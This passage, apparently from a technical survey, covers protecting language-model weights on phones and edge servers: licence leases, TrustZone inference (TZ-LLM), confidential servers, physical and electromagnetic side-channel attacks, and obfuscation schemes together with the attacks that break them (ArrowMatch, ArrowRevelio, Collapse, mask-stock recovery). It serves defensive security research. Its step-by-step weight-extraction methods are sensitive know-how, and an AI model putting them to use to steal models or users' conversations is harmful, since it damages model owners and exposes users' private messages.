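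A less resource-intensive method ties the model to an app instead of a device. Huang and colleagues' MMGuard rewrites a model so that it works properly only with a key computed partly from the app's signature. It protected 37 of 43 test apps and added 449 milliseconds to their start-up on average. Like other checks inside an app, it does not stop someone who controls the phone.

Licences that nobody checks online are easy to abuse. Sun and colleagues found that developers who had bought a model often shipped the licence unprotected inside their app. In 60 cases, apps from different companies carried the same licence, and one licence turned up at 12 companies. A supplier cannot count the devices using an offline licence, but an online check would at least reveal an unexpected number of them.

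| Source of the key | Works offline | Can the owner withdraw it? | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app | Yes | No | None, since it stops only people who lack the app |
| Fuses in the chip | Yes | No | Edge servers that the owner configures and that may lose their connection |
| Server, once at registration | After the first contact | No, once the device has stored it | Phones whose users are often offline for long periods |
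| Server, with regular renewal | Until the next renewal is due | Yes, if the TEE enforces the end date | Most phones and all connected edge servers |

### Renewals, updates and revocation

A device may run altered software after passing its check. Microsoft therefore recommends treating key release as a lease that lapses when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. A lease with an end date also helps with disconnected devices, which cannot receive a message revoking their key. The TEE can enforce the end date offline, but it needs a clock that the phone's owner cannot turn back.

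The right lease length depends on how long users go without a connection. With 30-day leases, 5 million phones would contact the key server about twice a second on average, and an attacker who took over a phone could keep using its key for up to 30 days. With one-day leases, the rate would be about 58 contacts a second, and a day-long outage at the key server would disable the assistant on every phone. Edge servers are fewer and almost always connected, so daily renewal causes few problems there.

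Ending a lease is mainly useful for keeping a suspect device from getting the next version of the model. This works only if the owner encrypts each version with a new model key. Ending the lease does not recover weights that a thief has already copied.

Sending a new 1.5 GB file for every correction is wasteful. Vinjam and Narukulla propose to send only the weights that have changed by more than a small threshold, each with its position in the model. They expect minor updates to change 2 to 5 percent of the weights and to save 95 to 98 percent of the bandwidth. That saving is the same as the share of unchanged weights, so it appears to leave out the cost of sending the positions. In the example assistant, a 2 percent update changes 60 million weights. A simple list needs 32 bits for each position and 4 bits for each value:

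60,000,000 × 36 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 270 MB,

which saves 82 percent. A 5 percent update would take 675 MB and save 55 percent. More compact ways of listing the positions would recover much of the difference, and the owner can send a changed adapter whole because it is so small.

When updates are small, a thief who stole the previous version already has 95 to 98 percent of the new one's weights, so the stolen copy goes out of date slowly. Old versions also keep their valid signatures, so an attacker could reinstall one with a known weakness unless the device records the lowest version it may load, in storage that the operating system cannot reset.

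The owner also has to maintain the list of approved software. Each update to the program that runs the model changes the program's fingerprint, so the owner must add the new fingerprint to the list before releasing the update, or the updated phones will lose the assistant. If the old fingerprint stays on the list too long, phones with a known flaw will keep receiving keys. Microsoft's guidance allows updates only through a trusted build environment, so that a change somebody makes on site shows up as a deviation from the approved state.

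## Running the whole model inside protected hardware

Running the whole model inside a TEE is meant to prevent the kind of copying from memory that Sun and colleagues demonstrated. On phones, the main obstacles are memory and speed. On servers, the TEE slows the model only slightly, but an attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to bypass it.

### TrustZone and its two worlds

TrustZone is the TEE built into Arm's processor designs, which most phones use. It divides a phone into a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system and all apps, and a secure world, which runs its own small operating system and a few trusted programs. Both worlds use the same processor cores. A core switches worlds by executing a special instruction that hands control to the security monitor, a small privileged program. While a core is in the normal world, the hardware blocks its access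 to secure memory, even if the operating system's kernel requests it.

Some devices, such as the camera and the neural accelerator (a chip component that performs the matrix multiplications in AI models), read memory without going through a core. TrustZone therefore also controls which devices can access secure memory and which ones the normal world can operate.

A language model fits badly into this design because it needs so much memory. Secure-world programs are usually small, but an 8-bit version of Meta's Llama 3 8B takes up 8.4 GB while it runs, and phones have at most 24 GB. If the phone reserved that much permanently, its apps would run short of memory. It could instead claim the memory for each request, but TrustZone can protect only eight regions, and each must be one continuous block of physical memory. When a phone has been on for a while, other programs' data is scattered through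 its memory, so the operating system has to move that data out of the way first.

The other difficulty is access to the neural accelerator, which usually belongs to the normal world, where photo and camera apps use it. Without the accelerator, Llama 3 8B took 164 seconds on a test board just to process a 512-token prompt.

### Where 11.6 seconds go

*TZ-LLM*, presented at EuroSys 2026, addresses both problems. It starts from a simple TEE version that loads the whole 8 GB model before computing anything, which adds 11.6 seconds to each request. Starting the software takes 2.3 seconds, clearing contiguous memory takes up to 4.2 seconds, and decryption takes 0.9 seconds. Reading 8 GB from storage at about 2 GB per second accounts for nearly all of the rest. Decryption is thus a small part of the delay, and clearing the contiguous memory that TrustZone requires can take more than four times as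 long.

The example assistant is smaller. If the last three steps shrink in proportion to file size, its 1.5 GB would take

(4.2 + 4.2 + 0.9) s × 1.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.7 s

on the same board, plus the time to start the software. That is still a long wait before every short reply.

### Loading while computing

TZ-LLM hides most of this delay by having the processor cores prepare later layers while the accelerator computes earlier ones. This works because a language model uses its weights in a fixed order, so the software can load them in advance. To prepare each part of the model, the software claims memory, reads the encrypted weights and decrypts them.

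The cores often have several jobs to choose from. TZ-LLM runs a computing step whenever one is ready, and otherwise prepares the weights that the earliest waiting step needs. It cuts the long preparation jobs into small pieces so it can interrupt them when a computing step becomes ready.

The normal world manages the storage, so it fetches the encrypted weights and writes them directly into the newly claimed memory. The secure world then locks that memory, decrypts the weights and checks them for tampering. This order avoids a second copy of the data and prevents the normal world from reading the decrypted weights.

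After a reply, TZ-LLM releases memory starting from the end of the model. If the phone has memory to spare, the first layers, which the next reply needs first, stay loaded, and the memory still in use remains one unbroken block. TZ-LLM also saves a copy of the software's starting state, which removes most of the 2.3 seconds.

The designers considered protecting scattered memory by adding a second layer of address translation to everything in the normal world. This slowed other apps by 2.0 percent on average and 9.8 percent at worst while it was active, and it did not stop devices from reading memory directly.

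### A small driver for the accelerator

The normal world's driver, the software that operates the test board's accelerator, has about 60,000 lines of code, including the parts of Linux it depends on. Moving all of it into the secure world would be risky because one exploitable mistake there could expose the weights. Switching the accelerator from one full driver to another also takes 32 milliseconds each time.

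TZ-LLM leaves scheduling and power management in the normal world and puts only about 1,000 lines into the secure world, enough to start a job and notice when it ends. When the model needs the accelerator, the secure driver places an empty job in the normal queue. Once that job's turn comes, the secure driver takes over in a fixed order:

1. It blocks the normal world from giving the accelerator new commands.
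2. It waits until any job already running has finished.
3. It gives the accelerator access to secure memory and starts the real job.

If the third step came before the second, a job that a hostile operating system had started earlier could read the weights. The secure driver also numbers its jobs so the normal world cannot repeat or reorder them.

### What TZ-LLM costs

The researchers tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights. How well TZ-LLM did depends on what one compares it with.

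| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed after that |
|---|---|---|
| The simple TEE version, without the accelerator | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model loaded from storage for each request | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer for summaries and app control, roughly 2.5–3.7 times as long in short chats | 1.3–4.9% slower |

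The middle row is a fair measure for an 8 GB model, since few phones could keep one in memory all day. A phone might well keep a 1.5 GB assistant in memory, so the last row matters more for the example. Leaving part of the model in secure memory between requests can narrow the gap, but that memory stays occupied.

The test machine was a development board with a fast solid-state drive, so the figures may differ on a real phone. Other programs ran up to 6.7 percent slower while the model read a prompt. TZ-LLM also suits some models poorly because it loads all the weights even if a request uses only some of them.

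Adopting the design requires changing about 360 lines in the kernel and 110 in the secure operating system. These changes are small, but a phone maker has to ship them because an app's owner cannot. The design protects the model's weights but not the conversation. The user's prompt starts in an ordinary app, where a hostile operating system can read it before it reaches the secure world.

### Confidential servers

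A TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it and the one that controls the data (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). In the example, the mobile operator runs the edge server's chip, the chip maker secures it, and the assistant's owner controls the data.

Most server TEEs protect a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others. The operator's software can start and stop a confidential virtual machine, but the processor encrypts the machine's memory and keeps that software from reading it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead. SGX requires trusting less code, since TDX includes a whole guest operating system, but SGX is harder to use with complex software.

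A confidential graphics processor extends this protection to the chip that does most of the model's computation. It must run alongside a confidential virtual machine, and the two encrypt everything they send each other.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured the overhead of running Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, inside protected hardware. Intel supported the study.

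| Protection | Loss of speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 4.8–6.2% | The same processor without protection |
| Intel TDX | 5.5–10.7% | The same processor without protection |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | 4.4–7.5% | The same graphics processor in normal mode |

Part of TDX's loss comes from using a virtual machine. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, it lost only 3.0 to 7.0 percent. The H100's loss shrank as requests grew longer or more of them ran together, because the fixed overhead of starting work on the chip then mattered less.

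These results apply to models that fit on one chip. When the researchers split the work between two Intel processors in one machine, the overhead rose to 12–24 percent for TDX and as much as 230 percent for SGX. The H100 does not protect the direct link between graphics processors, so confidential H100s have to exchange data through the host machine, which cuts the rate between rented machines from about 40 to 3 GB per second. The H100 also does not encrypt its own memory. Its successor, the B100, encrypts both the memory and the link, but Chrapek and colleagues could not measure the overhead because no cloud company yet offered the B100 in confidential mode.

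The cheaper option depends on how busy the server is. For single short requests, a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as Intel CPUs with TDX, but the costs were equal when 128 requests ran together. Longer prompts also favoured the GPU. An edge site with few users at night could therefore run a 3-billion-parameter assistant on CPUs with TDX, which also encrypt their memory.

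### Physical attacks on server memory

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated the TEEs of both Intel and AMD with equipment that cost under $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000. They placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket and recorded the encrypted data passing through.

The attack worked without breaking the encryption because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so someone who watches long enough can learn which encrypted patterns stand for which values. The researchers, who also controlled the machine's operating system, used these repetitions to recover the secret key with which an Intel machine signs its attestation reports.

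Whoever holds that key can sign a report for any software on any machine. Chuang and colleagues ran programs without TEE protection and still passed attestation. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own. A key server could therefore release the key to the assistant's model to an impostor that passed every check.

The attack needs physical access, but about 15 minutes may be enough, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum blockchain research forum. Many maintenance visits last longer than that. The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anybody had used the attack outside research.

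Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this weakness. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such physical attacks out of scope, and AMD announced no mitigations for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the encryption in existing processors. Deterministic encryption made it possible to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

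Attacks through the operator's software get a different response. AMD released a fix after researchers found that a hostile operator could corrupt data inside a protected virtual machine by changing a hidden processor setting (*SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*). According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company also fixed one flaw that required physical access, as an extra precaution. A model owner can therefore expect fixes for attacks by the operator's administrators, but should not count on them for attacks that require physical access.

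Chuang and colleagues recommend checking a processor's location, or accepting only individual processors known to be in secure buildings. A key stolen from some other machine is then useless. For the assistant, this means the key server needs a list of approved chips as well as its list of approved software.

The operator can also learn something without touching the hardware. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that lets the host machine trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. AMD says such techniques are already known and that its TEE does not promise to prevent them. In a language model, these traces put the conversation at more risk than the weights. Multiplying by a weight matrix reads every weight in the same order whatever the text, but looking up a token reads one row of a table, and that row identifies the token. In earlier research on ordinary machines, attackers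 who watched such lookups through a shared cache recovered up to 40 percent of English text.

### Power use and radio emissions

A chip's power use and radio emissions change slightly with the numbers it processes, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) does not prevent this. An attacker who knows the input can find a weight by predicting the emissions for every possible value (only 256 for an 8-bit weight) and comparing the predictions with many recordings. With enough recordings, the correct value fits best.

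In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network this way. The network ran on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a module for robots and other edge devices, and the probe was directly above the chip. Most weights required around 100,000 recordings or more, while earlier attacks needed millions. For one weight, combining several signals from each recording reduced this to about 10,000.

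Language models are harder to attack this way. The researchers had set most inputs to zero so that each result depended on one weight, but a language model does not allow this because it turns every token into a fixed list of numbers. They still picked up faint traces of the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, from a consumer graphics card 100 cm away behind glass. Using 2 million recordings and already knowing seven of eight neighbouring weights, they ranked the candidates for the eighth. In three attempts, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth out of 5,106. They do not consider this practical yet.

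The example's adapters are the most likely target, because a thief who has the public base model needs only them. Horvath and colleagues estimate that recovering a weight takes up to 2⁴⁴ guesses under favourable conditions. One adapted matrix in the example has 65,536 (2¹⁶) adapter weights, so recovering them all would take up to 2⁶⁰ guesses, about a billion billion.

Attacks that recover the conversation have progressed further. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran the same Llama model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and held a probe against the underside of its board. They used emissions from the model's last step, which scores every possible next token, to identify which of 50 medical and private words the model was writing, with 97.2 percent accuracy. For words absent from their training recordings, the right one was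 among their top 100 guesses, out of 128,256 possible tokens, in 67 percent of cases. They also reconstructed prompts and got the sensitive word right 88.7 percent of the time.

Those prompts all asked the model to say "hello" and one more word, though. The experiment also relied on a fixed processor speed, a trigger signal to line up the recordings, and over 120,000 recordings. A real attacker would face changing conditions and, in most edge servers, graphics processors that run many calculations at once. The result matters most for a robot or an unattended device that someone can reach with a probe.

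Metal shielding works well against a distant antenna but less well against someone who can open the case. Software can also shuffle the order of calculations or mix random numbers into them, but fixed-function accelerators often can't do either. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) therefore protected Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip, by changing how they trained the model. They trained several versions of each layer that do the same job and had the device choose among them at random for every input.

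The attacker's recordings then mix emissions from different weights. Kurian and colleagues measured leakage with a score t, which compares the difference between two sets of recordings with their random variation. A score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. For two versions whose weights lie a distance d apart,

t ≈ K ÷ √(C × d² + C₀)

where K, C and C₀ depend on the chip and the model. The further apart the versions, the weaker the leak.

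In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using two versions of the weights cut the second layer's leakage score from 312 to 101. The first layer's score barely changed, from 155 to 152, because most of its leakage comes from the input. With eight versions trained to differ strongly, most of the second layer's readings fell below 4.5, but the first layer still reached 42. Across the tests, the protected networks took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long to run. For the example assistant, storing two versions of every weight would double the file to 3 GB, so the owner could at most protect the adapters this way.

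### Data left in a shared graphics processor

A graphics processor holds the model's weights in its own memory, along with intermediate values that someone might use to reconstruct a user's messages. If the software gives that memory to another customer's program without erasing it, the new program can read what is left. The attacker needs only an account on the same machine, not a probe or other special equipment.

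The simplest defence is to give the assistant a whole graphics processor. Chrapek and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential mode did not support dividing one chip among customers in 2025 anyway. Data could still leak when the operator reassigns the chip, so the assistant's software should erase the chip's memory before giving it up. TZ-LLM likewise erases phone memory before returning it to the normal world.

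### Choosing for each place

| Place | Protection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Phone whose maker cooperates | Whole model in TrustZone, with the first layers kept in memory | TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so someone who opens the phone may read it |
| Other phones | No model on the phone, or work split with an untrusted accelerator | Requests need a connection, or part of the work leaves the TEE |
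| Edge server in a locked building | Confidential virtual machine with a graphics processor of its own, or Intel processors alone where there are few users | Technicians who can open the machine |
| Roadside cabinet | No model, only forwarding to the locked site | Slightly longer delay |
| Cloud | Confidential graphics processors with encrypted links | Staff of the data centre |

The gap in protection on phones is tolerable because the company already expects to lose the phone model one day. Losing the messages on an edge server is unacceptable, so a cabinet that someone can force open in 15 minutes is a bad place for them. Forwarding a text request to a locked site adds little delay to a reply that already takes seconds. A service that cannot tolerate the delay, such as one that steers a car, could run in the cabinet if it stores no personal data and uses a model whose loss the owner can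 accept.

In a locked building, the TEE protects against the operator's administrators, other tenants and intruders who arrive over the network. The model owner must still trust the people with physical access to the machines. The owner should require cameras, seals and visitor logs in its contract with the operator, and update the key server's list of approved chips whenever a technician replaces a machine.

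## Splitting the work between protected hardware and an untrusted accelerator

Running the whole model in protected hardware, as *TZ-LLM* does on phones and confidential graphics processors do on servers, requires support that many devices lack. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use an ordinary accelerator without trusting it. In a TEE-shielded partition, the TEE runs the light operations and holds a few secrets, while the accelerator does the multiplications with disguised weights. Researchers have proposed many such schemes since 2019, and by late 2026 others had broken most of the fast ones.

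### Why designers split the work

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying large matrices, which is slow in a TEE that has only ordinary processor cores. In tests for *SpliTEE*, a graphics processor generated replies of up to 800 tokens 10 to 27 times faster than an Intel TDX machine.

The model's other operations, such as normalising values and applying activation functions, need little arithmetic but are hard to compute on disguised numbers because they are not linear. Doubling the input of a matrix multiplication doubles the output, so halving the output gives the right answer, but an exponential has no such simple correction. The TEE therefore computes the non-linear steps itself and sends the multiplications to the accelerator.

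Early designs split the model more crudely. DarkneTZ (2020) put a few sensitive layers inside the TEE and left the rest outside. This approach suits language models poorly because, as *SecureInfer* notes, they spread sensitive information across layers, attention heads and even token positions, so a designer cannot easily choose which layers to protect.

Hiding a few individual weights has also failed. NNSplitter alters about 0.002 percent of a model's weights and keeps the true values in the TEE. According to *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), a thief can find the altered weights by sorting, because trained weights form a smooth curve when sorted and the altered ones cluster where the curve breaks. The thief can then retrain only those weights to get a near-perfect copy.

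### Mask, offload, restore

Later schemes disguise all the weights that the accelerator handles. Let X be the input to a layer, with one row per token, and W the private weight matrix. The schemes follow the same pattern:

1. **Mask.** The owner or the TEE replaces W with a disguised matrix O(W). Some schemes also disguise X.
2. **Offload.** The accelerator computes X·O(W), which takes nearly all the arithmetic.
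3. **Restore.** The TEE uses its secrets to turn that result into X·W.

Suppose the owner multiplies one column of the weight matrix W by 3, so that the accelerator never receives the true column. The accelerator's results for that column are then three times too large, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) divides them by 3.

This saves time only if restoring takes much less computation than multiplying. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, as in the example assistant, the original multiplication takes about 4.2 million individual multiplications per token.

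| Disguise | How the TEE undoes it | Multiplications or divisions in the TEE, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the columns | Puts the results back in order | 0 |
| Scale each column by its own factor | Divides each result by the factor | 2,048 |
| Add a multiple of one secret column to every column | Multiplies the input by the secret column, then subtracts the right multiple from each result | 4,096 |
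| Add an independent random number to every weight | Multiplies the input by the whole random matrix | About 4.2 million |

The last disguise, adding a random matrix R to the weights W, hides them best. The accelerator receives W + R and returns XW + XR for an input X, so the TEE has to subtract XR. But R is as large as W and has no pattern that would shorten the calculation, so computing XR takes as much computation as computing XW, and the TEE saves no work by using the accelerator. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, call this construction self-defeating.

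Every fast scheme therefore uses a secret with some structure, such as a reordering or a single repeated column. Because of this structure, restoring takes little computation, but an attacker also has a pattern to look for.

### From Slalom to TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard

Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019, started this line of work. It hides the user's input X from the accelerator but leaves the model weights W visible. *From Models to Services* (2026) explains that the trusted execution environment (TEE) sends X + R to the accelerator, where R is random, and subtracts RW from the answer to get XW. The TEE computes RW beforehand, so the user does not wait for it.

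Slalom works with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around on a clock. Suppose the prime is 101, the input is 3 and the weight is 4. The TEE picks a random number, say 50, and sends 3 + 50 = 53 to the accelerator. The accelerator returns 53 × 4 = 212, which wraps around to 10. The TEE then subtracts 50 × 4 = 200, which wraps around to 99, and gets −89, which wraps around to 12, the correct product. Because the TEE was equally likely to pick any number from 0 to 100, the 53 reveals nothing about the 3.

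The TEE also uses Freivalds' algorithm to check for cheating. It multiplies the returned matrix by a random vector and compares the result with what an honest calculation would give. This takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong answer almost never passes.

The owner of the example assistant also needs to hide the weights W, which is harder. Slalom can draw a new R for each input, but the disguised weights stay on the thief's phone for as long as the thief wants to study them.

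Soter (2022) multiplies each operation by a secret factor. TransLinkGuard (2024) shuffles the weights of each layer into a secret order before the owner ships them. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that the model still works because each layer's inputs arrive in a matching secret order, so the two shufflings cancel when the accelerator multiplies the inputs by the weights. Without the matching order, the output is nonsense.

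At one point in each layer, the values come out unshuffled, and the TEE must shuffle them again before the accelerator multiplies them by the next matrix. If the TEE only shuffled them, an attacker could work out the new order by comparing the values before and after. The TEE therefore adds a random mask before shuffling and subtracts the mask's effect after the multiplication.

TransLinkGuard protects the weights, but the accelerator sees several intermediate values in plain form. This matters little on the user's own phone, but on an edge server it would expose users' messages to the operator. The assistant's owner therefore could not use the scheme there, even if the shuffling kept the weights secret.

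Several of TransLinkGuard's designers followed it in 2025 with CoreGuard, which also aims to protect a language model's general abilities. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) count CoreGuard among the schemes that rely on lightweight transformations of individual columns, mainly scaling and reordering, and these transformations share a weakness.

### ArrowMatch compares directions

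A column of weights is a list of numbers, so it can be pictured as an arrow. Scaling the column changes the arrow's length, and reordering the columns changes its position among them, but neither changes its direction. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used this to break five lightweight schemes with an attack called ArrowMatch.

The attack assumes that the owner fine-tuned a public base model. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so each private column still points almost the same way as the public column it started from. Take a matrix with two columns:

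- The public columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- Fine-tuning turns them into the private columns (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1).
- The owner multiplies the first private column by 2 and the second by 3, then swaps them. The accelerator receives (0.3, 3) and (2, 0.2).

The thief compares directions with the cosine, which is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For (0.3, 3) and (0, 1), it is

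3 ÷ √(0.3² + 3²) ≈ 0.995.

| Exposed column | Cosine with public (1, 0) | Cosine with public (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 3) | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| (2, 0.2) | 0.995 | 0.0995 |

The table reveals the swap. To undo the scaling, the thief can shrink (0.3, 3) to the length of the matching public column, which gives about (0.0995, 0.995). This is very close to the private column (0.1, 1) and includes the owner's small change to the public column. ArrowMatch then corrects the lengths by training on the victim's answers to some queries.

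Matching is easier in a real layer, where each column has 2,048 numbers. Two unrelated vectors in two dimensions may point in similar directions by chance, but the cosine of two random vectors of length 2,048 is typically only about 0.02, so a correct pair at 0.99 is unmistakable.

### ArrowCloak adds one shared mask

Wang, Dong and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that turns the arrows. It draws one secret mask direction v for each matrix and adds a different multiple of it to every column before reordering them:

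w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Here wᵢ is the i-th private column, pᵢ is its secret scale, qᵢ is the mask's secret multiplier, and w̄ᵢ is the column the accelerator receives. The mask v is a secret combination of the private columns.

In the small example, let v be the sum of the two private columns, (1.1, 1.1). With the same scales as before and q₁ = 40 and q₂ = 60, the exposed columns become

w̄₁ = 2 × (1, 0.1) + 40 × (1.1, 1.1) = (46, 44.2)

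w̄₂ = 3 × (0.1, 1) + 60 × (1.1, 1.1) = (66.3, 69).

Both now point in nearly the same direction, and each has a cosine of about 0.7 with either public column. In a large layer, the remaining differences are no longer enough to identify the pairs.

To undo the mask, the TEE needs only one extra calculation per token, the product of the input and v. For BERT-base, a small language model, Liu and colleagues put this correction at 0.2 percent of the arithmetic the TEE would need to do all the protected multiplications itself. The overall saving is smaller because the TEE still has other work and must exchange data with the accelerator. On an Intel SGX machine, ArrowCloak cut the total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with shielding the whole model.

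### ArrowRevelio removes the mask

Every exposed column contains some of the same v, which reveals the mask. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues showed how to find and remove the mask with an attack they called ArrowRevelio.

The attacker uses singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the exposed columns vary most. Because the mask dominates, that direction is v or very close to it. In the layers that Liu and colleagues measured, the estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees. The attacker then removes that direction from both the public and the exposed columns and matches what remains.

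In the small example, the mask points along (1, 1). Removing this direction means subtracting from each column the average of its two numbers:

| Column | After removing the mask direction |
|---|---|
| Public (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Public (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Exposed (46, 44.2) | (0.9, −0.9) |
| Exposed (66.3, 69) | (−1.35, 1.35) |

The signs show which columns belong together. The attacker uses this pairing to estimate each column's scale and its share of the mask, then undoes both.

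Two numbers per column are too few to recover the fine-tuning as well. When the attacker removes the mask, they lose the information in one dimension and have to use the public weights there. BERT-base has 768 numbers per column, so losing one dimension hardly matters.

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and task and recovered 99.92 to 100 percent of the pairings. The three rebuilt classification models agreed with the victim models on 94.39 to 99.54 percent of test inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.59 percentage points of the victims' accuracy. The attack needed no queries or private data and took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base. The time for its slowest step grows with the cube of the number of columns, so a matrix 2.7 times as wide takes about 19 times as long, which is still practical for an attacker.

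The results for two image generators are less clear, because the images from their rebuilt copies had the same main subjects but differed in details such as backgrounds. None of the six models was a modern language model that writes long replies, though the mathematics does not depend on the task.

The obvious fix is to use more mask directions. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base with a task that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

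| Mask directions | Agreement of the stolen copy with the victim | TEE arithmetic, as a share of doing all protected multiplications inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

Using 512 directions protects the model, because 48 percent agreement on a task with two possible answers is no better than guessing. But with that many directions, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the accelerator.

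### Why the hardness argument failed

Wang, Dong and colleagues had argued that recovering weights from ArrowCloak was as hard as a known problem, Learning with Errors (LWE). LWE asks somebody to find a secret s from a random matrix A and the result

b = A·s + e (mod q),

where e is a set of small random errors and "mod q" means that the numbers wrap around at q. Without the errors, this is ordinary algebra. With them, nobody knows an efficient method for suitable sizes, and cryptographers base encryption on the problem.

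The public weights, the exposed weights and the fine-tuning changes satisfy an equation of the same form, with the fine-tuning changes replacing the errors. Liu and colleagues found three gaps in the argument.

The most serious flaw is that the reduction goes in the wrong direction. A proof that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as LWE must show that any fast method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve LWE. The argument instead shows that ArrowCloak's equation can be rewritten to look like LWE. This doesn't establish that ArrowCloak is hard to break, because many easy problems can be written in the form of a hard one.

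The two sides of the equation also have different scales. Converting fractions to whole numbers multiplies them by a factor such as 1,000, so 0.5 × 0.4 becomes 500 × 400 = 200,000, while the 0.2 on the other side becomes only 200. The published version has no step that corrects this.

Finally, LWE requires a random matrix and independent errors. In ArrowCloak, both come from the same private weights.

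Wang, Dong and colleagues had checked that the fine-tuning changes resemble the bell-shaped errors that LWE uses, but passing this check offered no protection. Liu and colleagues recovered every pairing in BERT even though all 73 protected layers had passed. They also recovered 99.91 percent of the pairings in an artificial victim whose changes were bell-shaped by design.

A sound LWE proof may still be possible for another scheme. According to a notice from zkSecurity, MOSAIC, which Chiang and colleagues released in July 2026, handles models of around 70 billion weights, and its security is based on LWE and a related problem. zkSecurity also reports that MOSAIC matched full-precision results on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. One benchmark does not establish quality on long replies, and an owner would have to check whether the proof covers the weights or only the prompts.

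### Masks from a small stock

When a random mask hides the data, such as the one TransLinkGuard adds before shuffling, the TEE has to subtract the mask's effect. Computing this effect for a fresh mask takes a full multiplication by the weight matrix. In Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, that matrix takes up 224 MB in the required number format, more than many TEEs can hold.

Saini and colleagues built two versions of this protocol on Intel SGX. The first used fresh masks and took 187 seconds to start replying to a 128-token prompt. The second prepared ten masks and their effects in advance, mixed them in random proportions for each use, and took 3.61 seconds. Across their tests, fresh masks were 37 to 55 times slower, which encourages designers to use prepared ones.

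All mixtures of the ten masks lie in the same ten-dimensional space, even though there can be an enormous number of them. An attacker who controls the phone's software can pass the TEE an input of zeros, so that the output contains only the mask. With a little over ten such outputs, the attacker can map the space and then filter the mask out of any output. The attacker can then use further chosen inputs to find where the secret shuffling puts each value.

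A single-threaded program recovered the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer in about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a model with 405 billion weights took about 100 minutes. The copy is exact and scored the same 82.34 percent as the original on a set of school mathematics problems. It ran at 240 tokens per second without the TEE, instead of 18 with it.

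Storing more masks only delays the thief, because the attack time grows in proportion to the number of masks. A TEE with 128 MB of memory can hold at most about 56 masks per layer of this model. Using a random subset of the masks each time also fails, because they stay in the same space.

The experiments were run on simulations of the protocols, under the assumption that the attacker can choose what the TEE masks. A TEE could try to detect false inputs, but the checks in Soter and a related scheme, TSQP, share a flaw. Both hide test questions with known answers among the real data, and build each question from a fixed set of ten. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn to recognise the tests just by watching the traffic, then answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

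### Collapse breaks the schemes together

Each attack so far targeted a particular design. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that many published schemes are combinations of four operations: adding a mask that touches only a few weights (S), adding a mask with few directions (L), scaling columns (D) and reordering them (Π). They proved that any affordable combination, however many steps it has, reduces to

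(W + S + L)·D·Π.

Stacking more of these steps therefore never leaves this family. Their attack, Collapse, targets its most general member.

| Scheme | What it does to the weights | Attacks that apply |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Alters a few weights | Sorting, Collapse |
| Soter | Scales | ArrowMatch; recognising the hidden tests |
| TransLinkGuard | Reorders | ArrowMatch, Collapse; the small mask stock if the builder uses one |
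| TSQP | Scales | ArrowMatch, Collapse; recognising the hidden tests |
| LoRO | Adds a mask with few directions | Collapse |
| ArrowCloak | Scales, reorders and adds one mask direction | ArrowRevelio, Collapse |

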